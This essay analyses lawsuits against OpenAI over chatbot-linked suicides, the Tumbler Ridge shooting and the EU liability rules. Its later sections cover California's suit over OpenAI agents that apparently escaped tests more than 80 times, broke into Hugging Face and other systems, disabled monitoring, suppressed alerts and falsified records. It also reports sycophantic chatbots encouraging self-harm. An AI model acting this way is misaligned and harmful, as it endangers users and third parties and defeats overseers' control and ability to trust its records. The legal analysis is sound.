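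*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the Raine family relies on the consumer expectations test. The test suits their case because jurors don't need an expert to tell them that a homework helper should not coach a child towards suicide. It would work less well for a chatbot that gave one wrong drug dose in 50,000 answers, since ordinary users know that chatbots make mistakes but have no particular expectation about how often.

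Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, the first such suit by a state. One of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges defective design, and it argues every version of the legal test for a defect. It alleges that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to offer unprompted suggestions about self-harm or violence, and that the dangers outweigh the benefits of having a chatbot at all.

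To support the second point, the complaint cites OpenAI's own warnings that AI could lead to human extinction. This is a poor use of AI safety arguments, because a court has to weigh the danger that hurt people, and a forecast about future systems is almost no help in deciding whether ChatGPT's design made it more likely to encourage a suicide.

### What would a better model have been?

The complaint is weakest on alternative designs. It proposes that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT "without the harm-causing features", which restates the allegation without describing a design. It also suggests that the company should have listened to its scientists and kept its safety teams, but that is better management, not a product design. A jury could not compare either proposal with the product that OpenAI released.

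This pleading may be sufficient in Florida, because the state's supreme court held in 2015 that a claimant does not have to prove an alternative design. The same pleading could fail in states that require such proof.

Being more specific is difficult. An engineer can say that a relief valve should have opened at three bar instead of six, and test that one change. To make a model flatter people less, a developer has to train it differently, which alters billions of numbers in the model and may affect anything else it does. The new version might contradict suicidal users more firmly but also refuse to discuss grief.

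But an expert can run both versions and count the harmful replies. Suppose the expert feeds the dead user's conversation, up to its last hours, into the released model 1,000 times, and 120 of the replies encourage self-harm. An alternative version given the same test produces 10 such replies. The alternative is clearly safer, and if it also performs about as well on ordinary tasks, the claimant has something close to the engineer's second valve. However, if the trouble built up over months, the test starts too late, because the alternative model inherits everything the first one wrote. Replaying the conversation from the beginning would require simulating the user as well, which gives the defendant many grounds to challenge the result.

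An earlier version of the product is probably the best alternative, because the company has already built and sold it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering and restored the previous version. Anyone harmed by the update could have pointed to that version as the alternative. Adam Raine died before the update came out, but his parents make a similar argument about the rules behind ChatGPT. According to Orlins, they allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its published list of content the chatbot must not engage with. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day to a few hundred, and the proportion about self-harm rose tenfold. The timing suggests a link, but a teenager whose condition was worsening for other reasons might show the same pattern.

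A safeguard that existed but did nothing is nearly as useful to the injured person. If OpenAI's system could flag a message with more than 90% confidence, an obvious alternative was to stop the conversation at that point and offer human help. This would wrongly interrupt some conversations, which the company could count from its own records. According to Thubron, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18 after the lawsuit, which suggests that the change was practical. Federal courts do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove a defect, but the claimant can use it to show that the repair was feasible if the company denies this. California's courts admit such evidence more readily in strict liability cases.

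The third kind of evidence is a comparison with rival models. If four chatbots receive the same 500 conversations and one encourages self-harm ten times as often as the rest, its developer will struggle to argue that a safer model was not possible. The developer might reply that its rivals refuse too much, or that the test conversations are unlike real ones. If every company's model fails equally often, the comparison helps the defence.

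All of these tests require the model that was running at the time, and chat logs alone are not enough. Developers retire models and change them without renaming them, so a claimant's lawyer should ask early for an order to preserve the exact version, along with its hidden instructions and filters.

### Is misalignment just a design defect?

A chatbot that agrees with a suicidal user to please them is a textbook example of misalignment. Safety researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and the San Francisco claimants allege a "sycophantic design", according to National Law Review. The shared term does not show that alignment failure is the same thing as a design defect, or that product law already deals with it.

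There is some truth in that, but a misaligned model is not always legally defective, and a defective one is not always misaligned. The agent that ran past its coin was misaligned, but nobody can sue over it because it hurt nobody. A model can also do exactly what its developer intended and still be defective. British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a mass shooting. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that under OpenAI's published rules for its models, ChatGPT was to "assume best intentions" without asking users to explain themselves. If the model followed that rule when suspicion was warranted, it was aligned with its developer and the fault was in the rule.

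A model's departure from its developer's intentions looks more like a manufacturing defect. The developer's published rules would serve as the blueprint, and OpenAI concedes in its own rules that its production models do not yet fully follow them. This argument would suit claimants because they would not have to propose an alternative design or weigh risks and benefits. But courts have mostly applied this category to single faulty items from a production line, and every copy of a trained model has the same flaw.

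Calling a model "misaligned" describes what went wrong, but the claimant still has to fit that failure into an existing legal category. Product law can deal with many alignment failures this way after someone is hurt. It is less useful when a model deceives its developer during testing, because nobody outside the company has the product yet.

### Did the chatbot cause it?

Claimants normally have to prove that the harm would probably not have happened without the defect. In the replay example, the released model encouraged self-harm 12% of the time and the alternative 1%. The alternative would have avoided about 11 of every 12 encouraging replies, so there is roughly a 92% chance that the defect caused the one at issue. If the alternative had encouraged self-harm 8% of the time, that chance would fall to a third, and the claimant would lose on this point even though the alternative was safer.

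The next link is the user's own decision. If an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that the teenager would have lived had the reply been different, the two links together come to about 55%, which is barely enough. If the expert's estimate is 50%, they come to 46%, which is too low. Jurors rarely multiply probabilities like this, and California tells them to ask whether the defect was a substantial factor, not whether it was the only one. But the calculation shows how a claimant can have good evidence on each link and still have a weak case overall.

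American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so a careless defendant is not considered the legal cause of the death. Courts make exceptions, for example when the defendant caused the state of mind that led to the suicide. OpenAI argues that something else caused Adam Raine's death, citing his earlier suicidal thoughts, his medication and his unanswered requests for help.

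His parents can reply that a chatbot used by millions of teenagers has to be safe for unhappy ones too. Another family has tried to rebut the argument in advance. The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy of 15 who died in April 2026, say that he had no history of mental health problems and had used ChatGPT for nearly three years without trouble, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They allege that it steered him from Stoic philosophy to nihilism over three months, and that 23 days before his death he asked it directly about ending his life. If a court accepts these claims, OpenAI will have fewer other causes to point to, though a lack of known illness does not prove that the chatbot was responsible.

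One set of conversations can also raise separate causal questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case continue alongside the state case. His reasoning, quoted in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, was that whether the model's behaviour caused her death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused his.

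### The threat that OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about gun violence. According to Tom's Hardware, the province alleges that the company's reviewers found a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that its leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold. OpenAI closed the account, and the shooter opened another.

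The province sued in San Francisco on 21 September, after dozens of suits by victims and families. It wants compensation that includes the cost of a new school. It claims that ChatGPT was a defective product that reinforced the shooter's violent thinking, and this claim raises all the difficulties described above. It also claims that people at OpenAI knew of a threat and kept quiet, which a jury can judge without knowing how a model works.

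The second theory has a different weakness, because the law does not usually require anyone to warn the police about a stranger. In 1976, California's supreme court made an exception for psychotherapists whose patients threaten to kill someone. OpenAI told the court in November that it should not be held to a therapist's standard (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The comparison is imperfect, since a therapist knows the patient and treats a few dozen people. But OpenAI's trained staff had allegedly read these conversations and reached a conclusion about them, which would put OpenAI closer to the position of a therapist than to that of a company that only runs a service for a billion strangers.

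Causation would still be disputed. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that the province asserts one telephone call could have prevented the shooting. That assumes the police would have found grounds to act and that their action would have remained effective for eight months. Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* reports that Altman has apologised for not alerting the police and that OpenAI would have reported the account under its current rules. The families' lawyers allege that the company stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". If so, the police would have had to recognise this threat among thousands of reports.

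OpenAI wants the families' cases heard in British Columbia, where damages would probably be much lower. The province argued in November that its own case should stay in California because the main evidence is there (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026). OpenAI had asked to keep all of the shooter's chat logs sealed, but on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered them made public, except for narrow redactions such as tactical advice about weapons (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The order will also help researchers and lawyers in other cases, who can now see how the model behaved over a long and dangerous conversation.

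### How states avoid the hardest questions

Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. A state making this claim under consumer protection law generally does not have to prove that the chatbot is a product or that it caused any particular death. In Florida, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment, and the state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

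A lawsuit brought by a state is the easiest route through an American court, but the penalties go to the state. A parent whose child died still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death, though documents that emerge in the states' cases could help.

The states also want a court to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). No scientist can currently certify such alignment, and the request has little to do with what the company told parents.

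### Europe's new rules

The European Union has answered several of these questions by legislation. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product whether customers install it or use it online, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer and cannot use its terms of service to escape liability.

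The directive's preamble may give chatbot developers a loophole, because it says that information is not a product and lists the content of media files and e-books as examples. A developer could argue that a harmful answer is only information, much as American companies argue that it is speech. The better reading is probably that the claim concerns the system that generated the answer, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this.

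A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but it depends on what people are entitled to expect, not what they actually expect. Courts must consider, among other things, foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users, any ability to keep learning after sale, and safety requirements in other laws. A claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. A better version does not by itself make the old one defective, so an earlier or later model would be useful but not conclusive evidence.

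The largest changes concern proof. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can require the company to present it in an understandable form, which would be valuable if the evidence were ten thousand pages of training records. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

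- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Under the preamble, claimants need not explain how an AI system works to show this difficulty. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Even so, they go further than Ramakrishnan's suggestion that American juries might infer carelessness from a malfunction, because European judges must apply them.

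Developers still have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge meant that nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was under their control. The standard is what was known in the field, so a company cannot plead its own ignorance of published research. The defence would fail for sycophancy, which researchers have described for years. It might succeed for a model that behaved well in every known test because it recognised the tests, and the injured person would then bear the loss, as under the English law of negligence. However, the preamble also states that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for it. This is hard to reconcile with the defence, and the two will conflict in cases about frontier models. Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances.

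Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it after the July break-in. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, but not property or data used only for work. It also does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy.

### National laws and an abandoned companion

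Each country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, but governments are often late. France adopted the previous version, from 1985, a decade late. If a country misses the 2026 deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts should interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to claim compensation from the state.

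Products placed on the market before the new rules' starting date stay under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. A chatbot released in November 2026 could injure someone in 2028 and still fall under the old rules, unless an update had changed it so substantially that it counted as a new product.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people whom the product liability rules leave out. It covered claims based on fault and would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could presume that the breach had caused the system's output. A job applicant rejected by a biased program could have benefited, and so could a business. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because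 it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics had argued that it overlapped with the AI Act and the product liability reforms, but it did not overlap for claims outside the product rules. Those claimants now depend on each country's ordinary law of fault.

### The same injury in San Francisco and Munich

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in California and Germany in January 2027, and Germany has implemented the directive. A 17-year-old girl uses the chatbot for homework, and over three months its replies begin to affirm her belief that her life is not worth living. She injures herself badly but survives. The replay tests give the same figures as earlier, 12% for the released model and 1% for a practical alternative.

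In San Francisco, her lawyers must first defeat the arguments that the chatbot is a service and that its output is protected speech. They may never see the company's records if they lose on either point, but if they win on both, they get far more of its internal documents than a German court would normally order. In Munich, the chatbot is a product by statute, and free speech is unlikely to prevent a claim for injury to a child. The company's best early argument there is that the chatbot's answers were information.

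Both courts would probably find a defect, since hardly anyone thinks a homework tool should behave like this, but they could disagree on causation. If an expert gives a 60% chance that she would not have hurt herself without the chatbot's encouragement, the overall probability is about 55%, and a Californian jury could find for her. If the expert says 40%, the overall probability is about 37%, and the jury should find for the company. German judges ordinarily demand more than a bare probability, so without the directive she would probably lose in Munich whichever estimate the expert gave. She could win there under the directive with either estimate, because self-harm is the kind of damage one would expect from a chatbot that encourages it. The court would therefore presume the link, and the company would have to disprove it, perhaps with evidence that she had hurt herself before.

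If an injured person wins in California, a jury could award her millions of dollars for her suffering and add punitive damages. German courts usually award a small fraction of that for pain and suffering, and they do not award punitive damages. A company choosing how much to spend on safety might therefore worry more about being sued in California, even if claimants win less often there.

Now suppose she is not physically hurt but develops a delusion that puts her in hospital for a month. The directive covers this if doctors recognise the condition. American states differ on whether they do. In an online gambling case, a federal court held that New York law requires a physical injury for a product liability claim, as Mondaq's article on generative AI companies notes. Three of the lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 concern delusions rather than deaths, so their outcome could depend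 as much on where the claimants live as on what the chatbot did to them.

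## Can a state act on danger before anyone is injured?

A state attorney general can often sue before anyone is hurt, which a private claimant in San Francisco or Munich cannot do. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and a series of similar incidents, none of which is known to have physically injured anyone. California officials had already concluded that the state's AI reporting law did not cover the attack. Bonta's lawsuit relies on two much older types of claim, unfair competition and public nuisance. As of early December, no court had ruled on either.

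### What California alleges

The state filed its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the company it controls. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company's own reports don't confirm 80 cyberattacks, and some of the incidents may have been minor, well short of what safety researchers usually call loss of control. Still, KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the number is higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

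The state alleges that agents got into software databases, websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The state also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

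The unfair competition claim relies on a statute that prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The nuisance claim is about the danger itself. The state is seeking court orders, the return of money or property OpenAI acquired through unfair practices, any profits from the misconduct, and a $2,500 penalty against each defendant for each violation.

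OpenAI answered that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers have had similar incidents, but that is a weak defence, as the case of the tugs without radios shows.

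The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to a passage quoted in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

### When a danger becomes a public nuisance

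Public nuisance is an old claim that governments have used against smoke, blocked roads and polluted rivers. In California a government generally has to show that:

- the defendant created, or helped to create, a condition that harms health or obstructs people's use of property
- the condition affects a considerable number of people at the same time
- it would reasonably disturb an ordinary person
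- the harm is serious enough to outweigh the social value of what the defendant was doing

In a public nuisance case, the government does not have to show that anyone has been injured. The American Law Institute's Restatement gives the example of storing explosives in the middle of a city, which is a public nuisance even if they never explode. Bonta's case depends on a similar idea, that OpenAI's testing endangered everyone whose computers its agents could reach.

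Judges have interpreted the claim broadly in several earlier cases. In 2000, Santa Clara County sued companies that had made lead paint decades before. A California appeals court upheld most of a ruling against three of them in 2017, because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing that it could poison children. The county did not have to prove whose paint was on which wall, and the companies had to pay to remove paint before it hurt more children. The case is a good precedent for acting on a danger, but it took nineteen years to reach a settlement, for $305 million in 2019.

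Courts have reached different results in opioid cases. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products, which a manufacturer no longer controls after the sale. The next year, a federal judge in San Francisco found the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable because its own pharmacists had filled suspicious prescriptions without proper checks.

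In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let states use federal nuisance law to limit power companies' carbon emissions, because Congress had already given that job to a regulator. Climate cases under state law have had more success. In 2023 Hawaii's highest court let Honolulu sue oil companies, treating the case as one about deceptive marketing instead of emissions. No federal agency currently has control over AI testing. If Congress gave one that control, OpenAI could argue that the agency had displaced lawsuits like Bonta's.

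OpenAI ran the agents on its own servers, so it is more like Walgreens or the owner of the explosives than a manufacturer whose product is already in somebody's home. The Oklahoma court's objection is therefore weak here.

Bonta will have more trouble showing that OpenAI affected a considerable number of people at once. A break-in at one company is normally a wrong against that company, and 80 escapes might be 80 separate wrongs. The Standard's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of impeding Californians' use of property by disrupting local organisations and services. It would help the state's case if many people lost a service at the same time. Otherwise, the state has to rely on attacks that have not happened, such as the ones it fears on power grids and hospitals.

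The size of that risk depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose each escape has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shutting down a hospital. Over 80 escapes, the chance of at least one shutdown is about 8%, which most people would find alarming. If the chance per escape is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one shutdown is below 0.1%. A judge can treat stored explosives as dangerous without this kind of estimate because people have long experience of what they do.

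The last element, social value, depends heavily on how the parties describe the conduct. California compares the potential harm with the social value of *unsafe* testing, which is close to zero by definition. OpenAI can reply that testing whether a model can hack is a valuable safety measure. It would be fairer to compare the same test with and without the missing safeguards. That comparison seems to favor the state, because OpenAI already had the monitoring system that it left off.

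Under the elements of nuisance, a judge who accepts the comparison with explosives could reasonably send the claim to trial. Another could reasonably dismiss it because a possible attack on a power grid is not yet a condition affecting anybody.

### Suing over what the company said

Bonta's deception claim is easier to prove. According to The Vanguard, the attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight. The state has to show that such a statement was likely to deceive reasonable people, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive them or that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. Since the monitoring was off, a judge could check the statement against the company's records without knowing much about AI safety.

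OpenAI might argue that its remarks about research were not advertising. Nike made a similar argument after critics accused it of using sweatshops. In 2002, California's highest court held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, which exposed them to a claim under the same statute. Statements about how a company tests its models look fairly similar to Nike's.

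Here too, vague statements are safer for a company than specific ones. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said in 2025 that "safety is our highest priority" (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*). It is hard to imagine a document that would prove this false, while a statement that someone monitors every test is much easier to disprove.

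The maximum penalties could also be much larger for misleading statements than for escapes. If a court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 for each defendant. For misleading statements, courts can count each time the company communicated them. California judges did this in a case about surgical mesh, and an appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson in 2022. If OpenAI had sent one misleading statement to 200,000 Californians, the maximum would be $500 million for each defendant, or 2,500 times as much as for the escapes. Taking away OpenAI's profits from the misconduct might narrow the gap, but it is hard to say what profit came from testing a model that the company never sold.

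A deception claim also doesn't cover a developer that says nothing about its oversight. If two companies run the same unmonitored hacking test and only one has promised constant oversight, the danger to the public is the same, but only the company that made the promise has deceived anyone. That company could fix the deception by changing its website to say that it monitors *some* tests, and keep running the hacking test unmonitored.

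The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires limit this problem, since large developers cannot stay completely silent. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The older one, its Preparedness Framework, covers models used inside the company. The one it wrote in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 is narrower and mostly covers models released to outsiders. SB 53's penalties apply to breaches of the newer document. The older unfair competition statute has the advantage that it could cover false statements in either.

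However, a company's disclosures can be used against it in court. The most striking number in Bonta's complaint came from OpenAI. On 16 September the company published a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to The Standard. Twelve days later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to restrict OpenAI's development of new models. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that the motion relied on the company's own security disclosures and on Sam Altman's calls for the industry to slow down. A cautious lawyer at another developer would probably conclude that disclosing less is better.

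That worry has limits. A company has to answer a subpoena whatever the consequences, and outside researchers found some incidents before the company disclosed them. Judges also consider how serious and wilful the misconduct was when they set penalties, so they could reduce the amount for a company that reported promptly. SB 53 goes further by exempting statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time from its ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A similar exemption would make sense for early incident reports under the unfair competition law, since first accounts, like OpenAI's in July, can be partly wrong.

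### Hacking law without a human hacker

A person who did what the agents did to Hugging Face would almost certainly have committed a crime. The unfair competition statute lets a claimant sue over business practices that break other laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that was not itself hacked, is already trying to use the statute this way. It sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that "somebody" should sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and Nvidia agreed to buy it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

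LASST must show that it lost something because of the attack, and it says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public. That may be enough to let it sue. In 2023, California's highest court let a doctors' association sue an insurer under the same statute because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's conduct.

The harder problem is the word "knowingly" in the hacking law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused somebody else to access them. The law normally attributes employees' knowledge to their company, but an AI agent is not an employee or a legal person. Some agents' reasoning described the attack as unethical, but no court has treated an agent's reasoning as its developer's knowledge.

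LASST relies on a 2025 California law that bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The law also applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", but the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

An early case shows how much a conviction can depend on intention. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the internet and crashed thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, even though he had not meant to damage the computers, because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. On the public evidence, nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

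There is better evidence that OpenAI was reckless, meaning that it knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason. Not For Private Gain points out that the company's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the hacking test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The test resumed on 7 July, three days after agents crashed an internal server. One employee said related incidents had been "happening for a while". But recklessness alone is not enough under the main hacking statutes. The federal one punishes reckless damage only if the defendant intentionally got into the computer.

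A prosecutor could try to combine what different employees knew, as a federal appeals court allowed a jury to do in 1987 with a bank whose staff had each seen part of an illegal pattern. At OpenAI, one team knew that agents had been communicating, and others knew that the test ran without the usual safeguards. Together, they knew of a danger, but no employee appears to have known about the break-in while it was happening. Courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but leaving the monitors off would count only if someone did it to avoid finding out, and nothing public suggests that.

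The argument gets stronger as incidents accumulate, because criminal law often treats near certainty as knowledge. Suppose a developer has seen 80 escapes in a million test runs. The chance of an escape on the next run is less than 1 in 10,000, so nobody launching it expects a break-in. But if the developer plans another million runs and changes nothing, the developer can be practically certain that some will lead to escapes. Hacking statutes were not written to address whether that amounts to *knowingly* causing a particular break-in.

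Legislators could make it an offence to test agents recklessly if the agents then break into someone else's system. In September, Uthmeier called for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). A law based on recklessness would be fairer than one based only on what the AI did, since even a careful developer's model may sometimes misbehave.

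### What a judge could order

Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI test and develop its models safely. In 2025 he was willing to let the company decide how to protect children who used ChatGPT, telling The San Francisco Standard, "We leave it to them for the how." A judge has to be more specific, because a company that disobeys an injunction can be punished for contempt and must know what would count as disobeying. If the order only said to "test safely," the parties would then disagree about what safety means.

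LASST's proposed order has a different flaw. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers through its agents, so an escape that nobody noticed would not violate the order.

A more useful order would name the precautions. The judge could require OpenAI to keep hacking tests off any network with a route to the internet, monitor every run, stop a test as soon as an agent gets out of its test environment, and tell the attorney general within two days. OpenAI says it has introduced stronger controls and better isolated its tests, so part of the order would make its current practice compulsory. The details would go out of date, but a judge can usually change an injunction much faster than a legislature can change a statute.

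Someone would then have to check. When Microsoft settled the US government's antitrust case in the early 2000s, the court's judgment created a committee of three technical experts who could read Microsoft's source code and interview its staff at the company's expense. A similar committee at OpenAI could stage mock escapes to test the alarms. It should also require records to be stored where the agents cannot change them, because agents have falsified records and suppressed alerts.

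Florida has asked for a much broader order, which would stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. No organisation has the authority to give that approval, and researchers do not agree on what test to apply, so a circuit judge in a rural county would in effect have to create a licensing system. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) explains Uthmeier's argument that the state needs to show only that it will probably win, and not that the harm would be irreparable. Even if that is correct, the underlying statute is about deceiving consumers in Florida, so it supports an order about what OpenAI tells and sells to them far better than one about research in California.

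Any order in these cases would also bind only OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta could keep testing as they liked unless someone sued them too.

### What the 2025 agreement adds

California already had an agreement with OpenAI about safety. The attorney general supervises charities, and OpenAI began as one. When OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control, Bonta's office agreed not to object, on certain conditions. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025 requires the corporation's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A committee of the nonprofit's board can order safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney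 general's office every quarter.

Unlike nuisance law, this gives the state a specific duty to enforce, which a company can breach without endangering anyone. If the records showed that directors had weighed revenue when deciding to continue a dangerous test, Bonta could take the dispute to the same San Francisco court. However, the duty falls on directors, while responders and technical teams made the known decisions in June and July. Neither of Bonta's two claims is for breach of the agreement, although its terms expressly preserve both sides' rights in other litigation.

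The committee's role in the July incident is unclear. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, and found no public evidence that its part-time members had their own staff to help them. The committee does use its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk v Altman that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. But the power to halt a release is of little use against a research model that escapes during testing and was never going to be released. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have asked about the sandbox if it had known there was a problem.

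The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major corporate changes, such as a sale of control or a move out of California. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of those changes. The agreement doesn't require OpenAI to tell the state when agents escape, and Bonta's office used subpoenas to ask about escapes. A settlement could add that duty and provide for experts paid on the same terms.
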